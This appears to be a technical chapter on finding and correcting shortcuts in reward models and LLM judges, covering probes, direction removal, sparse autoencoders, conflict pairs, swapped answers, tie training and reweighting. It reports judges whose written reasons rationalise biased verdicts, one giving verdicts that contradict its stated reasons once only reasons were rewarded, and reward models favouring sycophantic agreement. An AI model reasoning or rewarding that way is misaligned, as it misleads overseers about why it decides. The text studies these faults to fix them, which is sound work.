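A judge could choose an answer because it is longer and then write a plausible criticism of the other one. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's written reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of producing it. In one of their experiments, they rewarded only the reasons, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted the reasons it had listed. High rationale consistency therefore shows that a judge can name the faults people name, but those faults may not have decided the verdict.

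A developer can test whether a judge's stated reason decided its verdict by editing the answers. Suppose a judge prefers Short to Unwarned in the drain example and gives the missing safety warning as its reason. The developer restores the warning, which turns Unwarned into Full, and runs the comparison again. The judge should now prefer Full. If it still chooses Short and cites a new fault in Full, the missing warning probably didn't decide the first verdict.

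A verdict can also reasonably stay the same after such an edit if other faults remain. o3 found several faults in the first set of adverts, so the developer should correct the stated faults one at a time and then all together. Editing features that the judge didn't mention is also useful. If turning Short into a numbered list changes the verdict, but neither explanation mentions the layout, the explanations omit a cause of the verdict.

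### Reading and removing a feature in a scalar model

A scalar reward model outputs a score without an explanation, but its last step is simple. The final layer multiplies each number in the network's internal state, h, by a fixed weight and adds the results. Apart from any constant term, the score is r = w · h, where w is the list of weights.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from h while the reward model stays fixed. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, the probes identified harmless answers with 90.9% accuracy and helpful ones with 71.1%. Some of the other high scores may mean little. Probes on five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that they may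 have just picked the more common label every time. Comparing each probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always picking that label would show whether the probe had learned more than this.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the final layer may not use it. Wang, Huo and colleagues try to measure what the score relies on by calculating how close an answer's representation is to the centre of a group, such as harmful answers. This seems useful as a warning sign, since the policy's win rate rose from about 57% to 62.5% when they skipped training samples that were far from every group. But closeness is also calculated only from the representation, so it can't show which features the score uses.

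To test for use, the developer removes the feature and recalculates the score. Let p be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing it gives

h′ = h − (p · h)p, so r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p).

Suppose h contains only two numbers, 5 for helpfulness and 3 for length, and the weights are (1, 0), so the score is 5. A probe with p = (0, 1) reads length perfectly, but removing that direction leaves the score at 5 because the score doesn't depend on length. If the weights were (1, 0.5), the score would be 6.5 and removing the direction would lower it to 5, so length would contribute 1.5 points.

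The result is reliable only if the probe isolates the target feature. If the long answers used to build it were also more helpful, p might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction from the model with weights (1, 0) would lower the score from 5 to 1.76, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the model rewards length. The examples used to build a probe should therefore differ only in the target feature, as counterfactual pairs do.

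### Which biases a removed direction corrects

Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) applied this method to five reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models that differ in size and base model, one is from the research institute AllenAI, and one is an older model built on DeBERTa. For each bias, they averaged the representations of examples with the feature and those without it, then removed the direction given by the difference between the two averages.

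To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer that a language model had made much wordier. For overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer and measured how much accuracy fell. For sycophancy, they took questions that the model had judged correctly, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and counted how often the model then preferred the wrong answer. Arrows in the table show the effect of removing the relevant direction.

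| Reward model | Accuracy, ordinary correct answer | Accuracy, wordy correct answer | Points lost when the correct answer is hedged | Follows a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7 → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5 → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0 → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2 → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 | 58.3% |
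| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7 → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 | 30.8% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length, so its 83.7% came from a preference for longer ones. The four newer models often chose a shorter, incorrect answer over a wordy, correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Removing the direction reduced both faults but had little effect on the Skywork model built on Llama.

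The correction for length may not suit every kind of data. On RewardBench 2, the AllenAI model's scores already rose with length (a correlation of 0.37), and removing the direction found on mathematics problems raised the correlation to 0.44. Fein and colleagues regard this increase as a correction for the earlier penalty on long answers, but a developer worried about padded answers might see it as a worse result.

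Removing the hedging direction almost eliminated the penalty for uncertainty. On average, the models still scored the direct answer higher on questions they had judged correctly, but they now scored the hedged answer higher on questions they had misjudged.

A related experiment shows that removing directions can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and measured how well the level with the highest reward correlated with the model's success on the question. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Skywork model built on Llama, removing them lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing only half of each component left the correlation unchanged.

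The paper also reports two biases that earlier work on reward models had not described. One is a position bias, where the models score the correct option differently depending on its place in the prompt's list of options. Removal helped only some models with this bias. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for the smallest Skywork model.

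The other new bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how probable an answer was under that model, per byte of text, compared with the median for the other nine. They correlated this difference with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but all five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Answers in that style might simply be better, so these figures don't prove that the reward models favor the style itself.

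Fein and colleagues conclude that simple removal works for length, uncertainty and position but not for sycophancy or style. The evidence on sycophancy is strong. On one set of tasks, removing the agreement direction from the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B lowered the rate at which it followed wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model had been wrong and the user was right, the suggestion helped in 16.8% of cases, down from 57.0%. Removal also made the AllenAI model follow wrong suggestions in mathematics more often.

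The evidence for style is weaker because it comes from testing what a classifier can detect. The researchers trained a classifier to detect style, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. In four of the five reward models, the second classifier had an AUC between 0.53 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A single direction therefore seems to have held most of the style information that a linear classifier could find. Measuring the correlation between style and reward before and after removal would be a more direct test.

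A failed removal doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. In the same check, a classifier could still detect length in the smallest Skywork model, with an AUC of 0.77, after the researchers had removed one direction. The model evidently represents length in more than one way, and its score could depend on the length information that remained.

Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues treat any loss under 5 points as acceptable, which is generous because the top five models on the leaderboard differ by about that much. Removing the length direction had little practical benefit. When the reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model.

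### Finding features without naming them first

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only test for a feature that somebody has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders can split a reward model's activations into features that nobody specified. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post from 2024, describes an early attempt to do this on six layers of a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, with about 32,000 features per layer.

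Because removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, the researchers first estimated each feature's effect on the reward from gradients, then removed the 300 most promising individually and measured the change. One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, as did telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong."

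The preference against web addresses probably came from the training data. A commenter on the post counted 940 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained one, and 199 in which only the chosen answer did. A developer could have found the same imbalance by counting features before training. Another commenter asked whether the method was any better than reading high-scoring answers and editing them to test a guess, but the post doesn't compare the two. The author replied that the features can also reveal unintended changes in an edited answer, such as punctuation lost when somebody shortens it.

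The features explained only part of the reward. Removing the features for web addresses or for thanking the user did not close the gap between the edited answers and the originals. Features for film titles and famous people seemed to matter, but the author couldn't use them to write answers that changed the score as expected. The later layers, which are closest to the score, were the hardest to interpret. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in reward, and the preference model was weak even for its time, so the particular biases are weak evidence about current models.

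Edited answers can help when the internal evidence is unclear. Suppose a developer builds a direction for safety warnings from pairs such as Full and Unwarned, removes it from the model's internal representations, and finds that the model does just as well on the household conflict pairs. Either the model never used the warning, or it also represents the warning in some other way. If the original model still gives new answers lower scores when the warning is deleted, it does respond to the warning, and the direction captures only part of how it does so.

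## Building preference data that separates the rule from the shortcut

A reward model can learn a shortcut even when every label is correct. A developer who finds a shortcut may therefore have to change which pairs the model trains on, or how much each pair counts, as well as check the labels for mistakes.

### Why correct labels are not enough

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues explain how this happens in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026). They describe each answer by a list of numerical features. Causal features determine how good the answer is, while changing only the spurious features would never change anyone's preference. They also assume that the score is a weighted sum of the features, that training changes only the weights, and that the gaps between scores stay small, as they do early in training. The proofs are for DPO, whose loss in this setting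 has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss of a scalar reward model.

Let m be the better answer's lead, meaning its score minus the other answer's. When m is small,

−ln σ(m) ≈ (m − 2)² / 8 + 0.19.

The right-hand side is lowest when the better answer scores 2 points higher in every pair, whether it is much better or only slightly better. A score based on quality alone cannot produce the same gap in clear pairs and close ones, so the model can lower its loss by using any other feature that makes the gaps more equal.

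In this invented example, answers differ only in quality, measured in points, and length, measured in hundreds of words. The better answer is higher in quality by 3 points in half of the pairs and by 1 point in the other half. Within each half, it is 100 words longer in 75% of pairs and 100 words shorter in 25%. Every label is correct. The model's score is a × quality + b × length, where the weights a and b start at zero.

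The better answer leads by an average of 2 points in quality and 0.5 in length, so a first gradient step of size 1 raises a to 1 and b to 0.25. The model rewards length from the start. Minimizing the approximate loss gives the weights at which training settles:

5a + b = 4
a + b = 1

The coefficients on the left-hand sides are the average squared quality lead (5), the average product of the quality and length leads (1) and the average squared length lead (1). The right-hand sides are twice the average leads. The solution is a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. This model ranks every training pair correctly, but if a policy makes an answer 1 point worse in quality and 400 words longer, the score rises by 0.25.

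Moya and colleagues identify two ways a spurious feature gains weight. In mean spurious bias, better answers have more of the feature on average. In correlation leakage, the feature varies with the size of the quality lead, which can happen even when the feature is balanced overall. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of clear pairs, where the better answer leads by 3 in quality and is 100 words longer, and close pairs, where it leads by 1 and is 100 words shorter. Longer and shorter answers win equally often, but a weight of 1 on quality and −1 on each 100 words gives the better answer a lead of exactly 2 in every pair (3 − 1 and 1 + 1), so the model learns to penalize length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses preference pairs to update a language model's knowledge, likewise notes that its method cancels the average difference in style but does not remove the leakage.

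The general solution is

Σθ = (2/β)μ,

where θ holds the weights, μ the average difference between better and worse answers on each feature, Σ the average products of those differences, and β the constant in the DPO loss. Both μ and Σ are properties of the source of the data. Collecting more pairs from the same source estimates them more precisely, so the weights in the first example come closer to 0.75 and 0.25, and the weight on length never reaches zero.

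Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance after deployment into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of training pairs. The shift term stays the same as pairs are added, but it does harm only if the spurious features stop correlating with quality. In a simulation with a small neural network, accuracy on pairs with that correlation reversed was about 25% with either 2,000 or 128,000 training pairs.

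The theorem sets aside one exception. If workers choose at random with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for the difference in quality, the two channels cancel and length gets no weight. The close pairs then contain just enough reversed labels for the model to learn a small lead on those pairs. Labels derived from a written rule contain no such reversals, so a developer who uses them can't count on this exception.

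The assumption of small score gaps also matters. If training on the first example continued indefinitely, the weight on length would become negligible compared with the weight on quality. This is because of the close pairs with a shorter winner, where the model can raise the winner's score further above the loser's only by relying on quality. Without those pairs, the two weights would end up equal. Teams that make one pass through the data will not reach either limit, but the comparison shows that the most valuable pairs are close ones in which the better answer lacks the spurious feature.

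### Conflict pairs as training data

Adding such pairs is the most direct remedy. Suppose the length example has 1,000 pairs, so the longer answer is better in 750 of them. If the developer adds 250 close pairs and 250 clear pairs in which the shorter answer is better, the longer answer is better in exactly half of each group, and b falls to zero.

If the developer adds 2,000 such pairs, b falls to −0.25, so the model now penalizes length as strongly as it once rewarded it. Fein and colleagues found that four recent reward models often rejected wordy correct answers, which they think was an overcorrection for length bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on examples against list formatting, and the models' choices then agreed less often with people's, possibly for the same reason. A developer should therefore check the balance separately within close and clear pairs, and stop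 adding pairs once the better answer has more of the feature in about half of them.

Real networks won't follow this arithmetic exactly. In the GENIES experiments, six examples were enough to redirect most models, but a preference for shorter answers survived when 10% of the training pairs contradicted it. It is safer to add conflict pairs in stages and test the model after each stage.

The main limitation is that the developer has to identify and measure the feature. In a forum post about the ICML paper, *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, the researchers call these pairs "aimed preferences" and note that developers can't build them for a feature they haven't thought of.

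Conflict pairs are essential when the rival rule is a weighted sum of the right criteria. A model that scores answers as 4 × safety + helpfulness doesn't use any spurious feature, so teaching it to ignore length or lists won't help. It learned a safety weight of 4 because no conflict pair in its training data had a helpfulness gap above 3. Suppose the developer adds pairs in which the safer answer leads by 1 point of safety and trails by 9 points of helpfulness. The smallest weights that put every right answer ahead by at least 1 point are then 10 for safety and 1 for helpfulness.

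The labels for these pairs have to come from the written rule. In the household example, the hired workers chose the safer answer in only 40% of conflict pairs, so buying more of their labels would teach the wrong priority. If the safety graders also justify each grade by naming the worst fault in the answer, the developer can rank the faults by severity and correct any label that favours the answer with the graver fault.

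### Swapping answers between prompts

A developer can also weaken shortcuts without identifying them first, by making new pairs from answers already in the dataset. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between preferences caused by how well an answer meets the needs of its prompt and those caused by an artifact, such as length or bold type, that anyone could see without reading the prompt. An answer that suits one prompt is usually useless for another, but its artifacts stay the same.

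The method first shuffles the dataset twice to give each prompt two partner prompts. Suppose the blocked-drain question has the answers Full and Risky, and its partners are the questions about mould and candle wax, each with two answers of its own. The drain question now has six answers, which make 15 pairs. The pair of Full and Risky keeps its original label. Full and Risky each beat all four borrowed answers, which adds eight pairs with a winner. The remaining six pairs contain only borrowed answers and are ties.

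Most of these pairs are too easy to be worth training on, so the researchers train an ordinary reward model on the original data and run it on a random half of the new pairs. They keep a pair only if the predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the target, which is 0.5 for a tie and 0 or 1 otherwise. They then train a second reward model on the original and retained pairs.

Swapping works because a winning answer becomes a losing one when it appears under the wrong prompt. Before filtering, each originally preferred answer wins five of its nine decided pairs and loses four. The longer answer won in about 60% of the original data, but it wins in only about 51% of all the decided pairs, because in a borrowed pair the longer answer is equally likely to be right or wrong.

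Liu and colleagues tested the method with a 9-billion-parameter model on 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets, and trained the final version on 2.4 million pairs. The model's average score on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat pairs and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain a lack of improvement on reasoning but not a four-point drop.

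They also trained policies with both reward models and compared the answers with GPT-4's. The new policy's win rate was 43.3%, slightly above the old policy's 41.1%. After a statistical adjustment for length, the new policy's rate was 52.5% and the old policy's was 33.5%. Answers became about 30% shorter, so the main benefit was similar quality in fewer words. The ties contributed little, since without them the adjusted win rate was still 51.7% and the score on a separate conversation benchmark was slightly higher. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that this kind of augmentation is effective.

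The labelling rule for swapped pairs is risky for a developer who puts safety first, because it assumes that even the rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt. But Bad recommends a mixture that gives off toxic gas. The labelling rule ranks Bad above a harmless answer about candle wax because Bad is at least about drains, while the intended rule ranks the candle-wax answer higher because it is safer. The developer should leave unsafe answers out of the swaps or label the swapped pairs with the written rule.

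A flexible model could also fit the new pairs and keep the shortcut. It could first check whether both answers suit the prompt and, if they do, favour the longer one. The developer still needs to test the model on pairs in which both answers suit the prompt.

An edited copy of an answer gives a closer comparison than an answer taken from elsewhere. The developer can train on both kinds of edit used in the earlier tests, labelling Full as better than Unwarned but tied with the numbered-list version of Full. Reviewers should check every edited pair, because the model will now learn from any mistakes in the edits.

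### Tied pairs with labels in both directions

The standard loss needs a winner, so a developer can't label a pair as tied. Moya and colleagues leave the loss unchanged and assign the winner at random, so each answer wins about half the time over many ties. The developer can also enter each tied pair twice, once with each answer as the winner.

If m is the difference between the scores of the two answers, the combined loss from entering a pair both ways is

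L(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ln(1 + e^m).

Its slope is

dL/dm = −1 / (1 + e^m) + 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) = σ(m) − σ(−m) = tanh(m/2).

The slope has the same sign as m, so gradient descent always moves the two scores closer together. The slope is zero only when the scores are equal, where the loss reaches its minimum of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Unless the scores are equal, the two labels don't cancel, because the gradient is larger for the label that the model's scores contradict. For example, if the model scores one answer 2 points higher, the label that prefers that answer contributes a gradient of size 0.12 that widens the gap, while the other label contributes one of size 0.88 that narrows it.

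If two answers are equally good but only one is a list, training can close the gap between their scores only by reducing the weight on lists. The weight on quality doesn't affect the gap, because the answers don't differ in quality. This makes ties, or pairs of equally good answers, useful against features that nobody has identified. The answers in a tie may differ in length, tone and vocabulary at once, and training reduces the model's reliance on whatever combination of these separates the scores.

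Ties can't correct the faulty trade-off in a reward of 4 × safety + helpfulness, because that reward already gives equal scores to answers with equal grades on both criteria. Tied answers must also be equal under the whole rule. Full and Refusal are equally safe, but entering them as a tie would teach the model that helpfulness doesn't matter.

In the first length example, suppose half of the training pairs are now ties whose answers differ by 100 words. The weight on length falls from 0.25 to 0.11, and the weight on quality rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78. If the answers in the ties differ by 200 words, the weight on length falls to 0.04. When spurious features vary equally in all directions, Moya and colleagues prove that

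new spurious weight / old spurious weight ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²),

where α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ the average squared spurious difference in those pairs, and σ² the average squared difference in the ties. The limit for this example is 0.5 with ties that differ by 100 words and 0.2 with ties that differ by 200 words. The proof also needs a technical stability condition.

The following table compares a tie entered in both directions with a conflict pair in which the better answer lacks the spurious feature. It shows how strongly each pushes against the spurious gap when the quality gap in the conflict pair is negligible.

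| Score gap due to the spurious feature | Conflict pair | Tie entered both ways |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

When the shortcut is strong, a tie trains the model against it almost as hard as a conflict pair does, although the tie uses two training examples. Once the model ignores the feature, the tie stops doing this, but the conflict pair continues and can teach the model to penalize the feature.

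Many developers already have ties but discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) quotes the developers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar answers before DPO. A team without such data could let annotators mark two answers as equally good. The forum post also suggests asking a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or another model check the result. According to Moya and colleagues, near-ties also work as long as the spurious difference is large compared with the difference in quality.

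Picking the winner of a near-tie at random avoids a bias that close inspection can introduce. People are most easily swayed by appearances when two answers are almost equally good, so the answers they pick would tend to have more of the spurious feature, and training on those labels could strengthen the shortcut.

A commenter on the post raised the more serious difficulty that the people who certify the ties may also be judging by appearances. One of the researchers agreed that the method can't do better than the best judgement available. But if careful reviewers find two answers equally good, the pair can still teach a model to ignore whatever makes one look better at a glance. This could work for polished answers with subtle errors, provided the reviewers take the time to find them.

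### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested ties on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, by having it recommend one of two invented hotels. Which hotel was better depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. The descriptions also gave irrelevant facts, including the building's age, the lobby's size and the number of employees. In training, these facts had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value.

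The researchers trained one model with DPO on ordinary pairs alone and two others on the same pairs plus ties. Each tie paired two hotels of almost equal value, whose irrelevant facts differed greatly in the informative ties and little in the uninformative ones. The researchers then tested the models on hotels with the correlation intact, removed or reversed.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
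|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The first two models would score the same on a held-out test from the training source, but their scores differ by 23 points when the correlation is reversed. Extra data can't explain the whole effect, because both sets of ties were the same size and training on the informative set led to a score 10 points higher.

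Surprisingly, the model trained with informative ties was more accurate with the correlation reversed than with it removed, probably because it still gives the irrelevant facts some weight. When those facts are almost perfectly anticorrelated with value, they shrink the better hotel's lead in every pair, but rarely enough to change the winner. Facts that vary at random can change the winner when two hotels are close in value.

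The share of ties is unclear. The post describes adding 30% ties, but the paper sets α, the share of ordinary pairs, to 0.3, which would make 70% of the data ties. The post also reports that adding 10% ties substantially reduced the spurious weights in other experiments. A developer should try several proportions.

This is also a much easier problem than judging chatbot answers, because the researchers knew each hotel's value exactly and could list every irrelevant fact. The trained model was a policy, so the experiment tested an implicit reward model, which can generalize differently from a scalar one. In the simulation with a small neural network, which is closer to a scalar reward model, making 25% of the pairs ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the correlation was reversed. The improvement appeared only with larger training sets.

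### Choosing ties on a budget

The slope tanh(m/2) also shows which ties are most worth adding. When a tester turned the worse answers to five household questions into numbered lists, their scores changed by 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0.8 and −0.2. If each list is as good as the original, all five edits are candidate ties. Training on the blown-fuse tie, with a gap of 0.8, would reduce the preference for lists with a slope of 0.38, compared with 0.05 for the candle-wax tie, with a gap of 0.1. A developer who can add only two ties should choose the fuse and the drain, which have the largest gaps.

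In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a procedure. They train a model on ordinary pairs alone and use it to score both answers in every candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest gaps, whichever answer scores higher, and train a new model from the same starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

A large gap doesn't guarantee a useful tie, because the two answers may differ in several spurious features, and closing the gap can reduce reliance on one while increasing reliance on another. The researchers therefore also derived a more exact measure, called influence, which accounts for the direction of a tie's effect and how much the other data counteract it. In simulations with linear models, influence correctly predicted 99.8% of the time whether a single tie would raise or lower reliance. But it requires gradients and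 an estimate of the loss function's curvature, which take a lot of computation for a language model, while gaps require only scores. If spurious differences follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same pattern as in the training data, choosing the largest gaps is provably the best method on average among those that use only gaps.

The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3.2 1B, with a hotel task and a safety task. In the safety task, the preferred answer was always the safe one, and it usually contained more copies of an emoji. Deleting the emojis from a safe answer produced a tie. With 500 ties chosen by gap, accuracy on examples with the correlation reversed was 92.1% in the hotel task and 68.4% in the safety task. With 500 ties chosen at random, it was 74.6% and 59.3%. Choosing ties by influence did about as well as choosing them by gap, which takes less computation, in the hotel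 task and worse in the safety task.

These ties were exact or nearly exact by design. In real data, a large gap may instead mean that one answer is better and the reward model has scored it correctly. Suppose an edit that was supposed to change only the layout of Full also deleted its safety warning. A good reward model would score the two versions far apart, so the procedure would select them, and training would teach the model to ignore the warning. Choosing the largest gaps could therefore pick out the pairs in a pool that were wrongly labeled as ties. Graders should check every selected pair, which takes less work than checking the whole pool.

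### Reweighting pairs and building in invariance

Another approach keeps the original pairs and reduces the influence of those that seem to teach a shortcut. *DynaCF* makes copies of each preferred answer with different formatting, tone or wordiness. During training, it compares the preferred answer's lead over the rejected answer before and after each edit. If the lead changes greatly, the pair gets less weight:

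weight = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the lead, plus a fixed penalty multiplied by the share of edits that reverse the verdict.

Suppose a preferred answer leads by 0.9 with its list formatting and by 0.6 without it. The change is 0.3 and the verdict stays the same, so the weight is 0.7. If removing the formatting instead turns a lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.2, the change is 0.7 and the verdict flips, so the penalty also applies. Any penalty of 0.2 or more then lowers the weight to the minimum of 0.1.

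The method improved two reward models on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, *DynaCF* | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, weights fixed before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
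| Qwen3 8B, *DynaCF* | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

Scores on the normal pairs also rose, so the models seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones when style gives no clue. An earlier attempt to reweight a Skywork model's training data raised its score on hard pairs by 14 points but lowered its score on easy pairs by 14. The smaller model in the table still only reached chance on the hard pairs. The method raised that model's overall score on RewardBench 2 from 63.5% to 66.1% but barely changed the larger model's score.

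When *DynaCF* calculated the weights once, before training, the result was worse than with ordinary training. A model that hasn't yet learned any preferences gives no useful information about which pairs will mislead it. More frequent updates gave better results, but each update requires scoring the edited answers again.

Reweighting can't supply evidence that the data lack. If the better answer is a list in every pair, changing the weights won't separate quality from list formatting. The method may also reduce the weight of a pair whose label is correct and informative, just because the current model relies on the pair's formatting. It tests only the preferred answers, so it can miss a spurious feature of the rejected ones.

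Ye and colleagues, who described how a reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user, address the problem in the model itself. Their method learns a group-invariant kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two answers are, and the group is a set of changes that should not affect the verdict, such as adding filler phrases. An invariant kernel gives the same similarities before and after these changes, so the changes can't affect a reward that depends only on those similarities. Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on data unlike the training set. Deciding which changes belong in the group is difficult because the extra text in a longer answer may be padding or a necessary warning.

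### Choosing among the remedies

For the household data, the developer should first collect conflict pairs with large helpfulness gaps, because they are the only remedy that can teach the model how far safety outweighs helpfulness. Ties are a sensible next addition because they also act on features missing from the developer's list. After each change, the developer should repeat the earlier tests on pairs kept out of training and look for new shortcuts as well as the old one, because a model can replace one spurious feature with another.

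Most of the evidence comes from small models or synthetic tasks. The studies also use different data and measures, so their results do not show which remedy works best.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Main cost | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict pairs | The spurious feature or disputed priority, and the right label | Finding and grading the pairs | GENIES, with a 30B model: six examples often enough, but 10% of the data too little for length | Misses unnamed features; can create the opposite bias |
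| Answers swapped between prompts | Which prompt each answer belongs to | More than three times as many training pairs | Liu and colleagues: a 9B model and 700,000 pairs from public datasets | Can favour a dangerous answer over a harmless irrelevant one; lowered the reasoning score |
| Edited answers | Which changes matter and which don't | Writing and checking edits | Bharadwaj and colleagues: better on vagueness and jargon, worse on lists | Edits change other features; can overcorrect |
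| Ties with balanced labels | That two answers are equally good under the whole rule | Certifying ties | Moya and colleagues: simulations and a 1B model choosing invented hotels | False ties erase real criteria; no effect on a wrong trade-off |
| Ties with the largest score gaps | The same, plus scores from a trained model | A second training run | *Selective Tie Learning*: a 1B model, with hotels and planted emojis | May pick out the false ties |
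| Reweighting during training | Edits that preserve quality | Rescoring edited answers throughout training | *DynaCF*: 4B and 8B models on public benchmarks | Can't replace missing conflict pairs; may discard useful labels |
| Invariant kernels | Changes that should never affect the verdict | A different training method | Ye and colleagues: tests on data unlike the training set | Ignores useful information if the set of changes is too broad |
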